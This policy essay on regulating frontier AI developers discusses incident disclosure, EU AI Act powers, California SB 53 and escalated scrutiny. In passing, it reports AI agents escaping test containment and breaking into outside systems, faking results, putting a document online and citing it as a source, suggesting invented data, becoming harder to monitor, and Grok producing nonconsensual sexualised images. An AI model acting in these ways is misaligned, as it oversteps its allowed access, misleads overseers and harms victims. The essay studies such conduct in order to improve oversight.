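On 16 September OpenAI promised to report incidents more systematically, and published six that it had not disclosed before. The Standard (2026) explains that an incident will qualify for reporting even if it harmed nobody and happened only once, and that the policy covers models from development to public use. In one of the six incidents, a model put a document on the internet and then cited it as a source. In another, a model suggested ways to invent data it had failed to find. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that OpenAI was also introducing an internal process for raising safety issues.

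None of the six incidents had significant consequences. But OpenAI already knew about a more serious one, the Australian Medicare break-in, which became public eight days later. OpenAI had a good reason not to describe it on the 16th, because Services Australia had confirmed the security hole only the day before. It could still have said that it was holding back a more serious case until the victim had fixed the problem. Without that note, readers had reason to think the six mild incidents were typical of what OpenAI had found.

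On 25 September, OpenAI said that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, according to Global News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). A day later, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of incidents. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. It is searching roughly 50 petabytes of data and expects the search to take months, according to The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack remains the most severe case it has found.

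These numbers count different things, so they can't be compared directly. The six are incidents that OpenAI chose to describe in public. The 100 are organisations it contacted, and one agent may have affected several of them or one organisation several times. The tens of thousands are events under investigation, many of which may turn out to be trivial. California's lawsuit cites at least 80 incidents. According to Inc. Russia, the state alleges that most of the intrusions OpenAI told victims about had not become public, including some that exposed employees' personal data. If that is true, OpenAI was much better at telling victims than at telling everyone else. A regulator should ask separately whether a developer told victims, officials and the public.

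OpenAI's new policy will also make its record harder to compare over time. It lowers the threshold for reporting an incident, so the number of reports should rise even if the models behave as before. OpenAI could keep the old and new figures comparable by marking which incidents would have qualified under its earlier practice.

### How long did each developer take?

Anthropic's July review, which found the three intrusions described earlier, covered more than 140,000 evaluation runs. In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident, so the July count was not final. OpenAI's agents had started using their message board during training, and a review of evaluation runs would miss anything similar in Anthropic's training.

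Google and Meta have also disclosed breakouts linked to tests by Irregular, though Google did so only after a newspaper asked about them. For five cases with known dates, the table shows how long each developer took to learn of the event and then to make it public.

| Case | Event | Developer knew | Public knew | Event to knowledge | Knowledge to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: message board | From 12 May | About 26 May | 5 August | About 2 weeks | About 10 weeks |
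| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September | Up to 54 days | At least 43 days |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | 21 July | 9 days | 1 day |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Late July | 30 July | About 3 months | 9 days at most |
| Google: three companies | May | Late July | Mid-September | 2 to 3 months | About 7 weeks |

For the Hugging Face attack, the fourth column gives the date OpenAI named its own models. The public had known about the attack since 16 July. OpenAI first described the message board at a security conference on 5 August.

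The two fastest disclosures were the ones closest to the Hugging Face news. By 20 July, another company had already announced the attack and was investigating who was behind it, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its part secret for long. Anthropic published while the whole industry was under scrutiny. Both companies might have disclosed anyway, but a regulator learns more from a quick disclosure when the firm could easily have said nothing.

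Most of the discoveries also depended on someone outside the company. Anthropic searched its records because of OpenAI's announcement, OpenAI found the Medicare break-in during the review that followed the Hugging Face attack, and Google learned of its case from its contractor. The message board is the only case in the table that a developer's staff noticed on their own around the time it happened, and they didn't recognise its importance.

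After July, companies searched old records and employees took odd logs more seriously, so they detected and recognised more incidents. Many of the incidents that became public in August and September had happened in the spring. These reports are strong evidence that developers had been missing incidents, but weak evidence that their models suddenly began to behave worse. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 cases from several major developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the right to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

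### Did the announced fixes work?

A firm can truthfully report that it has fixed a problem and still be open to similar failures, as OpenAI was in early July. On 5 and 6 July, the company blocked the routes through which agents had taken over its internal service, and told the software's maker about the flaw. Two days later, different agents got onto the internet through a flaw that OpenAI didn't know about. In a progress report on 7 July, OpenAI could truthfully have said that it had completed every planned repair. A more useful report would have said whether anyone had tried to get the agents out again after the repairs.

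Outsiders can test a fix to a public product themselves. In January 2026, the social network X announced limits on xAI's chatbot, Grok, after users had produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people. X said that the Grok account on its network would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Nine Reuters reporters then gave the Grok chatbot ordinary photos of themselves and one another and asked it for sexualised versions. They often told it that the person in the photo had not consented.

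| Dates of the tests | Requests | Sexualised images produced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 successful requests in the first round, the reporters had also warned Grok that the person was especially vulnerable. Similar requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama all failed. xAI did not answer detailed questions from Reuters and replied with its standard line, "Legacy Media Lies".

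The lower share in the second round is only weak evidence that xAI had improved the chatbot, because a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. The reporters also chose their requests deliberately, so the percentages don't measure how often Grok did this for ordinary users. But the results show that the chatbot still produced such images easily two weeks after the announcement.

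Reuters also found that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing images in such large numbers. The announcement was therefore at least partly true of the public account, but many readers would have taken it to cover the chatbot too. A regulator can prevent this kind of misunderstanding by requiring a firm to list every product a fix covers and every product it doesn't.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, and the European Commission both opened investigations into X over the images that January. They can demand a record of what xAI changed and when, which journalists can't get by typing requests into the chatbot. They can use the Reuters tests to decide where to look.

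### What Facebook's assessors missed

Hiring an outsider to check progress doesn't solve the problem if the outsider relies on the firm. A 2012 FTC privacy order required Facebook to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers did this work and concluded that, from February 2015 to February 2017, Facebook's privacy controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information.

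In December 2015, midway through that period, Facebook learned that a researcher had passed user data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. The assessments did not prevent this or reveal it to the public. The scandal broke in the press in March 2018, and Facebook later said that up to 87 million people might have been affected. In 2019 the FTC alleged that the company had violated the 2012 order, and Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion.

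The assessors may have done what was required of them, which was to judge whether Facebook had a reasonable system of controls. A company can have a policy on outside apps, staff to enforce it and records of both, and still leak data. In 2019 the FTC issued a new order that requires the assessor to gather and test evidence independently, without relying primarily on what Facebook's managers say. The FTC can also approve or remove the assessor.

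OpenAI's quarterly progress reports to Canada's privacy commissioners could have the same weakness if they describe procedures and the commissioners never see results. If a report says "We now monitor agents' reasoning," for example, a commissioner or auditor could ask how many known incidents the monitoring catches when the firm replays old logs through it.

### Do firms that report themselves improve?

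The best evidence for trusting self-reports comes from pollution control. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) studied industrial facilities that voluntarily reported their own legal violations to the US Environmental Protection Agency and committed to policing themselves. Regulators then shifted some inspections away from these facilities. Toffel and Short found that the facilities improved both their compliance and their environmental performance, so the lighter treatment seemed justified.

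This is good news for a regulator that wants to encourage disclosure, but it applies only partly to AI developers. The facilities came forward voluntarily, while OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident after researchers had already published it. Such an admission is weaker evidence of a firm's intentions. A developer with a doubtful safety record also resembles the facilities with poor records, and Toffel and Short's earlier study found no strong evidence that those facilities improved.

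Toffel and Short, like the researchers who studied Responsible Care, could check firms' claims against government data. No regulator has comparable records for AI developers. If OpenAI reports fewer breakouts next year, its agents may have become safer, its monitoring may have weakened, or it may have narrowed its definition of a breakout.

### Measuring what the reports miss

No one has measured how well AI developers' reports match what happened. The cases from 2026 show that an accurate report can leave out something important, but we can't tell from them how common this is, because we know only about the omissions that someone later exposed.

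A regulator could start to measure it with a method that biologists use to count fish. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. If few of the fish in a second catch have marks, the lake must hold many more than the first catch. The same reasoning works for two teams that search a developer's logs separately:

estimated incidents = (first team's finds × second team's finds) / finds that both teams made.

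If the developer's own staff find 40 incidents and an outside team finds 30, with 12 on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100 incidents. The developer found 12 of the outside team's 30, so it detects about 40 percent of incidents.

The method tends to undercount incidents, which would make the developer's record look better than it is. Both teams will tend to find the most obvious incidents, so their lists will overlap too much. If 20 of the incidents were on both lists, the estimate would fall to 60 even though the real number might still be 100. Both teams would also miss anything that left no trace in the logs, including cases where an agent succeeded in erasing the trace. The outside team therefore needs to work without seeing the developer's list, use different search methods and, where possible, compare the logs with records held by other companies. OpenAI could let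 a team try this on a random sample of the 50 petabytes it is already searching.

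## Which duties can regulators enforce on AI developers today?

The European Union can enforce the widest set of duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand a developer's documents, test its models, order changes and impose fines, though by early December it had publicly used only the power to demand information. California can penalise a large developer that doesn't follow its own safety framework. Most other governments have to apply older laws or rely on developers' consent.

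### The EU's powers, step by step

The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever it is based, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. Developers generally have to document their models and publish a summary of their training data. If a model could cause harm on a large scale, which the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must also test it, reduce the dangers, protect it from attackers and report serious incidents. These dangers include loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Developers who publish such a model's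 weights still have these extra duties, according to the news site Arab48.

If the Commission doubts that a developer is meeting its duties, it can respond with increasingly severe measures:

1. Informal contact, in which officials ask questions and the developer decides what to share.
2. A simple request for information, a letter that states its legal basis, what the developer must provide and by when.
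3. A request by formal decision, if the developer doesn't answer properly.
4. An evaluation, in which the AI Office or experts appointed by the Commission test the model.
5. Required measures, such as carrying out a neglected duty or reducing a particular risk.
6. A restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

The distinction between simple and formal requests is familiar from EU competition law but does not come from Article 91 of the AI Act, which describes only one kind of request and says that the developer "shall supply" the information. Under competition law, a firm may decline to answer a simple request, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. The firm must reply once the Commission adopts a formal decision. Stan reports that under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer just for refusing an information request. If that applies to simple requests too,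 a developer gains little by waiting for a formal decision.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check whether the developer is complying, but only if the information it has already requested is insufficient. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists, even if the developer's answers were sufficient. In both cases it must first consult a board of national representatives. The Commission can demand access to the model through an API, which lets outside software use the model, or by other technical means, including access to source code. Britain's AISI can request access but can't require developers to grant it.

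The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The percentage sets the limit for developers with a turnover above €500 million, so one with €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. A start-up with €100 million could owe up to €15 million, or 15 percent of its turnover. The AI Act uses the previous year's turnover, which favours companies that grow quickly. If a developer's turnover grew from €10 billion to €30 billion in a year, its maximum fine would be €300 million, or 1 percent of its current turnover.

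Even the largest fine deters a developer only if it is likely enough. If skipping a safety measure were worth €250 million to a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the chance of the maximum fine would have to exceed about 42 percent to deter it. A recall order could cost a developer much more than any fine, because the developer would lose its EU sales while the order lasted.

### What signing the code of practice changes

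The Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 to help developers comply with the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers must obey the Act whether or not they sign the code. They can sign it or comply in another way, as Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, but Meta refused when it came out.

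If a company signs the code, the AI Office can compare its conduct with the code's specific commitments. A company that doesn't sign has to explain its own methods and convince the Office that they are adequate. The Act also requires the Commission to consider commitments made under the code when it sets a fine.

Outside testing shows how the code can add to the law. In November Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told journalists that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Act's text contains no such requirement, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, points out in *Toward a Federal Framework*. Virkkunen may have meant the code's safety chapter, which calls for outside evaluators in many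 cases. If so, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised testing that a company that hasn't signed the code could try to avoid by finding another way to prove its model is safe.

### From voluntary access to formal questions

In May, the European Commission wanted to examine models with strong hacking abilities but could not yet compel access, so it depended on each company's willingness to help. OpenAI offered to let it use GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Anthropic had held four or five meetings with officials about Mythos without agreeing to give them access. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say whether the Commission had asked for access to Mythos.

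*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing both Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September. The Commission's new powers may have helped the agency get access to Mythos 5, because Anthropic now knew that officials could demand it. But the Commission has not announced a formal evaluation under Article 92, and Anthropic may have had its own reasons to agree.

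The AI Office sent its first simple requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative and thinks the requests show that it now expects developers to have their documents ready. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety and about 20 received questions about copyright and training data. She confirmed in October that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients.

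The Act's duty to report serious incidents was already producing some information. On 7 September, two days after OpenAI publicly admitted that its agents had used DSEwiki, the Commission confirmed that the company had filed a report on the incident. The Act requires such reports "without undue delay", but Regnier would not say when this one had arrived. Without that date, nobody outside the Commission and OpenAI can tell whether the company reported in time.

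On 11 September, Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" AI models in extreme cases. This reminded OpenAI and Anthropic that the EU has a severe sanction available, but he named no model or conduct that would lead to a recall, so they could not tell how close they were to one.

*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), relaying the Euronews report, says both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission does not appear to have publicly confirmed that judgement.

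The Commission has, however, described the questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* explains that officials asked each company about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the escape had affected the EU, and what the company had since changed in its risk assessment, safety and security. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also wants to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI had already admitted this about Astra in September, so the Commission was following up on the company's own disclosure.

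Reports differ on when the Commission sent these questions. Bloomberg and Euronews say it sent requests about the incidents in October, but according to ECO, Virkkunen said that specific questions went out on Friday, 6 November. These may be different letters, since KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) reports that each company received two requests. It also reports that the companies' replies arrived on 24 November.

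Virkkunen told journalists that the Commission had received incident reports but still lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. A legal duty to report incidents therefore left much the same gap in the Commission's knowledge as voluntary disclosure. To narrow it, the Commission would also have to ask how thoroughly the companies had searched for incidents.

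On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. The Commission had not then officially found that either company had broken the law.

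The Commission has followed responsive regulation fairly closely, moving from informal talks to legal requests when the voluntary answers reportedly fell short. But OpenAI released Astra in September, while the Commission was still asking its first round of questions. Three civil-society groups, along with researchers and members of the European Parliament, have urged EU leaders to back the full range of measures, from evaluations to market removal and fines. They also want the EU to become able to verify what companies tell it. That seems right, because the Commission can't fine a company for a false answer without first discovering that it is false.

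### Does the AI Act apply to a model in testing?

The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development of a model before its developer puts it on the market. This has a sensible purpose, since a university or a start-up shouldn't have to satisfy a regulator before trying out an idea. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that the exclusion also covers the break-ins, because they happened during tests.

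A Commission official disagrees, according to the Italian technology site Punto Informatico. The official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. But the exclusion depends on what the developer has put on the market, and a hacking agent is not a product on sale. In the Commission's favour, the exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and agents that reach the open internet are in the real world. However, the Act's definition of such testing seems to refer to planned trials, and OpenAI did not plan this one.

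Bloomberg's sources describe a different argument, that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 of the Act supports this, because it requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, sale or use. The reference to development would have little effect if the Act never applied at that stage. The companies could answer that the duty begins only when a model goes on sale, and that the developer must then review how it made the model.

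The Commission may not need either argument for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July, two days before the attack began. If that release included the EU, Sol was on the market and the exclusion for testing before release no longer applied. OpenAI has a much better defence for the research prototype that ran most of the agents, because it never meant to release that model. Anthropic's position similarly depends on which of its three models it had released when each break-in took place.

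If the companies win this argument, the Commission could act against a developer over a released model's poor safety documents but not, under this Act, over an unreleased agent that breaks into a European hospital. Computer-crime and negligence laws might still apply, but unless legislators changed the Act, the AI Office would have no authority over the period before release, when the best-known failures of 2026 occurred. No court has decided the question yet.

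### California holds developers to their own rules

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are". California therefore only has to compare what a developer promised with what it did, without deciding how safe a model must be.

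The Midas Project made such a comparison in September and alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times, as Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to comply with SB 53. In it, the company committed to assessing each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each danger, OpenAI would assign the model to one of three risk tiers, each with different safeguards.

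OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The system cards for these models did not mention any tiers.

OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies with the law. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and it says the newer document explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements. This is only a partial answer because, according to the Midas Project, the older framework has no category for loss of control, which was the danger in the Hugging Face attack.

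Anyone can check that the tiers are missing from the system cards, but it is harder to say whether the omission broke the law. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers internally, in which case a court would have to decide whether SB 53 or the framework itself required the company to publish them. If OpenAI never assigned them, it would have to persuade the court that the older assessment was an adequate substitute, which would be difficult for a danger that the older framework leaves out.

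The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If a court found one violation for each of the three releases, OpenAI would owe up to $3 million. If it counted the four missing assessments for each release separately, the limit would be $12 million. OpenAI could afford either amount, so an official finding that it had ignored its own rules would probably hurt it more than the fine.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, enforces SB 53. By early December, he had announced no SB 53 penalty against OpenAI. He is suing the company, but the penalties he seeks per violation are far below SB 53's maximum, so the suit gives little indication of whether he accepts the Midas Project's argument.

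The law also gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, since the Midas Project could make a specific accusation against OpenAI only because OpenAI had made a specific promise. A legislature can reduce this problem by specifying which dangers every framework must cover and which results every developer must publish, even if it lets developers choose the tests.

SB 53 is also narrow in scope. According to CSIS, all the current US state bills define catastrophic risk by very high thresholds, such as more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, while the EU also counts disruption of infrastructure and violations of rights. Hundreds of agents can escape from a test without causing harm close to the American thresholds. An earlier California bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down (a "kill switch").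 None of the newer state laws that CSIS compares includes this duty. OpenAI asked Newsom this year to add shutdown controls and independent audits to SB 53.

### Other American rules

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act resembles SB 53 but requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it was not in force during any of the 2026 incidents. Even if it had been, it would have covered the Medicare break-in only if New York counted an intrusion into a foreign statistics portal as a safety incident.

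Illinois has approved a similar law, SB 315, that also requires outside evaluation. Companies that operate in several states may have to follow the strictest rule on each point, because training a separate model for Illinois would be impractical.

These state laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 his administration asked Congress for a national law that would override them. CSIS argues that the states' experience should inform a federal law. Congress could apply that experience by keeping the duty to follow a published framework. If it replaced the state rules with only voluntary promises, American regulators would lose the few AI-specific duties they can enforce.

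The FTC is running the main federal investigation, which is examining whether leading AI companies are putting consumers at risk in violation of consumer-protection law. On 14 October it served OpenAI and Anthropic with civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, for documents on their safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. The FTC can force a company to produce records, but it has no AI safety standards to compare them with. It will probably have to show that a company treated consumers unfairly or misled them about something that mattered to them.

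The FTC could argue deception if a company told customers that its safeguards stopped agents from leaving a test, and its own logs showed otherwise. It would be harder to argue that an attack by unreleased agents on another business had wronged the developer's customers. The FTC also can't usually fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It must first obtain an order, often through a settlement, and can then seek penalties if the company breaks that order. It took this route with Facebook.

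### Are undertakings a useful middle course?

An undertaking lets a regulator obtain specific promises without first proving that a company broke the law. California obtained several from OpenAI in October 2025. OpenAI wanted to restructure so that it could eventually sell shares to the public, and it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. In return, it signed a memorandum with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

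The memorandum left OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in control of the new for-profit company. It required the foundation to add, within a year, one director who was not on the company's board, and to give the foundation's Safety and Security Committee adequate staff and resources. Under the terms Delaware's attorney general announced, the committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

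A year later, the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), written by critics of the restructuring, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. The report is advocacy, and the critics had already written to Bonta in May to complain about the board. On 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, the foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to its board. Two of its 11 directors now sit only on the foundation's board, and the other nine also have duties to the company's investors.

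The critics identified a real conflict of interest, but their complaint is mostly about what Bonta agreed to. He asked for one more separate director, and OpenAI appointed one on time. If he wanted a majority of the foundation's directors to be independent of the company, he needed to ask before the restructuring, when OpenAI still needed his agreement.

The critics' claims about safety deserve more caution. The report card's summary says OpenAI has dissolved four safety groups since the restructuring, but its detailed section spreads these closures over roughly two years, so some came before the memorandum. The critics may be right to doubt that the safety committee has enough staff, but the public can't easily check, because "adequate" resources could mean three people or 30. Bonta could ask how many people work for the committee, which releases it has reviewed and whether it has ever ordered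 a delay.

The memorandum also shows how an undertaking can fail to cover the next problem. The committee's power to halt a release would not, by itself, have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test. A regulator negotiating a similar agreement now should make it cover training, testing and internal use.

According to Cornelißen, the European Commission usually holds a structured dialogue with a developer before ordering it to act. The developer can offer commitments during the dialogue, and the Commission can then make them binding. If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, binding commitments would be a quick way to end the proceedings. The Commission would have a stronger position than Canada's AI minister had in his talks with OpenAI, because it can already impose orders and fines if negotiations fail.

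### Guidance without fines

Britain has no law specifically for frontier AI, and the government's proposed power to inspect AI firms was not yet law in early December. Existing regulators can still act within their own fields, as Ofcom did when it investigated X over Grok's images. Australia has announced a regulator that could impose penalties but has not passed the legislation.

Japan's 2025 AI law deliberately leaves out fines. The government can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights, give the companies guidance and publish its findings. This makes it easier for officials and companies to cooperate, and a firm with Japanese customers may care a great deal about public government criticism. But publicity has little effect on a firm that doesn't mind a bad reputation. For a developer with a doubtful safety record, Japan's approach offers regulators little beyond the lower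 levels of the enforcement pyramid.

The table compares the main powers over AI developers in early December 2026.

| Authority | Demand information | Test models | Order changes | Fine | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Yes | Yes, with access to source code if needed | Yes, including recall | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Information requests since 24 August; no announced evaluation, order or fine |
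| California attorney general | Yes, by subpoena | No power under SB 53 | Through a court | Up to $1 million per SB 53 violation, through a court | Subpoenaed and sued OpenAI; no announced SB 53 penalty |
| FTC | Yes | No dedicated power | Through a settlement or legal proceedings | Mainly for breaking an earlier order | Served demands on OpenAI and Anthropic |
| UK government | No frontier AI power | Only with consent, through AISI | No frontier AI power | No frontier AI power | AISI tests models by agreement |
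| Japanese government | Relies on cooperation | Only with consent | Guidance only | No | Unclear for frontier developers |

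## Should a poor record bring closer scrutiny?

A poor record should bring closer scrutiny, because scrutiny catches more problems and gives the firm a reason to behave well enough to escape it. Economists have worked out the second effect in detail, and evidence from pollution control mostly supports it. For AI, the hard part is measuring the record without punishing developers for reporting their own failures.

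### Harrington's two groups

The theory began with the puzzle of why American firms complied with pollution rules much of the time, when comparing the expected fine with the cost of compliance should have led them to ignore the rules. In Connecticut, for example, officials knew of about 800 violations in an average year but imposed penalties for only 21 of them, at an average of $221 (Heyes 2000, *Implementing Environmental Regulation*).

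In *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, Harrington (1988) modeled an agency that divides firms into two groups according to their last inspection. The agency rarely inspects firms in the light group, but it moves any firm it catches violating the rules into a strict group, with more inspections and higher fines. A firm that passes an inspection in the strict group has a chance to return to the light one.

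Suppose complying costs a firm 10 per period. In the light group, the regulator inspects 20 percent of the time and charges no fine. In the strict group, it inspects 50 percent of the time and fines a violator 16, and a firm that passes one inspection returns to the light group. The firm values money in the next period at 0.95 times the same amount now.

The expected fine in the strict group is 0.5 × 16 = 8, so a firm that cared only about the present would violate and pay. But this firm also wants to leave. Let *L* and *S* be its expected total costs from now on, starting in the light or the strict group, if it violates in the light group and complies in the strict one:

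*L* = 0.95 × (0.8*L* + 0.2*S*)

*S* = 10 + 0.95 × (0.5*L* + 0.5*S*)

The solution is *L* ≈ 53 and *S* ≈ 67, so moving to the light group saves the firm about 14. Complying in the strict group gives it a 50 percent chance of that saving one period later, which is worth about 6.6 today. The net cost of complying is therefore 10 − 6.6 = 3.4, which is less than the expected fine of 8, so the firm complies.

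In the light group, a violation saves the firm 10, while the expected loss from being moved to the strict group is only 0.2 × 0.95 × 14 ≈ 2.7, so the firm violates every time. The regulator takes five periods on average to catch it, and the firm then needs two periods on average to get a clean inspection. It therefore spends 2/7 of its time in the strict group and complies about 29 percent of the time.

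The regulator's average inspection rate is also 2/7. If it inspected every firm at that rate and always fined violators 16, the expected fine would be about 4.6 and no firm would comply. Splitting firms into two groups gets some compliance without the regulator ever collecting a fine, because firms comply whenever they could be fined for a violation.

The firm still breaks the rule in five periods out of seven. A regulator might accept that for late paperwork, but not for the security of a dangerous model's weights, where one violation could be catastrophic. The firm would also comply in the light group if strict supervision were itself burdensome enough, for instance by delaying releases. In this example the burden would have to be about 28 per period, nearly three times the cost of complying. It is simpler to run the same checks on every developer before any irreversible step, and use each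 developer's record to decide how closely to watch everything else.

### Does the threat of strict treatment work?

In *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, Raymond (1999) showed that Harrington's result may not hold when firms differ and the regulator doesn't know their compliance costs, which is the normal situation with AI developers.

Heyes and Rickman (1999), in *Regulatory dealing*, explain the original puzzle another way. An agency may overlook violations in one area to get compliance in another. If complying costs 15 in each of two areas and the maximum penalty is 10 in each, a firm will violate both rules and pay 20. If the agency offers to ignore one violation in exchange for compliance with the other rule, the firm will accept and pay only 15. An AI regulator should be wary of such bargains. If it overlooked late incident reports in return for access to models,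 it would lose the information it needs to keep a record.

In the laboratory, people comply more in the strict group than in the light one, though the difference is smaller than theory predicts. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, had 114 students choose repeatedly whether to comply. In one version, complying cost 200, the expected fine in the strict group was 150, and a clean inspection there gave a 90 percent chance of release to the light group. In theory, the students should always have complied in the strict group and never in the light one. They complied 63 percent of the time in the strict group and 11 percent in the light one.

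The best estimate of what closer scrutiny achieves in a real industry comes from enforcement of the US Clean Air Act. The EPA can label a plant with serious or repeated violations a "high priority violator". The label brings more inspections, higher fines and deadlines for repairs, and a plant loses it only after resolving every outstanding violation. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates the effect of this escalation from records on 107,705 plants in seven polluting industries between 2007 and 2013. About 88 percent of the plants stayed in compliance throughout, and only 4 percent got the label.

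Nobody could observe the same plants without escalation, so Blundell and colleagues modelled each plant's decision whether to invest in pollution control. In the model, a plant that is out of compliance weighs the cost of investing each quarter against the inspections, fines and labelling it expects if it doesn't. They used the investments that plants actually made to estimate how burdensome plants find each of these, allowing for differences between plants. They then simulated a system in which all violators faced the same fines and the label itself placed no burden on plants.

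| Simulated change | Pollution damage per plant per quarter | Fines per plant per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $1.53 million | $320 |
| No escalation, same total fines | $4.04 million (up 164%) | $320 |
| No escalation, same damage | $1.53 million | $1,980 (up 519%) |
| Fines doubled for high priority violators | $1.48 million (down 3%) | $360 |

Escalation matters a great deal in these estimates, but making it steeper adds little. Escalation was more valuable when the economists allowed plants to have different costs, which partly answers Raymond's concern. The $4.04 million figure is imprecise, with a standard error of $1.19 million. Because the simulations kept the EPA's inspection rules as they were, the study is good evidence for treating repeat violators more harshly but only indirect evidence for inspecting them more often.

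An AI regulator would save less than the EPA does by varying its scrutiny, because there are so few frontier developers to watch, but it would still free scarce specialists for the firms that most need scrutiny. Closer scrutiny should mainly mean more thorough examinations. Heyes points out that firms can invest in making themselves hard to inspect, and argues that frequent inspections encourage this while thorough ones discourage it. A developer that expects frequent but shallow checks might keep fewer logs.

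### What belongs in a safety record

The record should cover at least five things.

| What to record | What should count most | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | The harm that could have followed, as well as the harm that did | An OpenAI agent read only aggregate statistics and program files in Australia's Medicare portal, but it had broken into a government server to do so |
| Repetition | A similar failure after a warning | OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet a day after its hacking tests resumed in July |
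| Speed of disclosure | The time between learning of an incident and telling victims, officials and the public | Google told the public about its model's three break-ins some seven weeks after learning of them |
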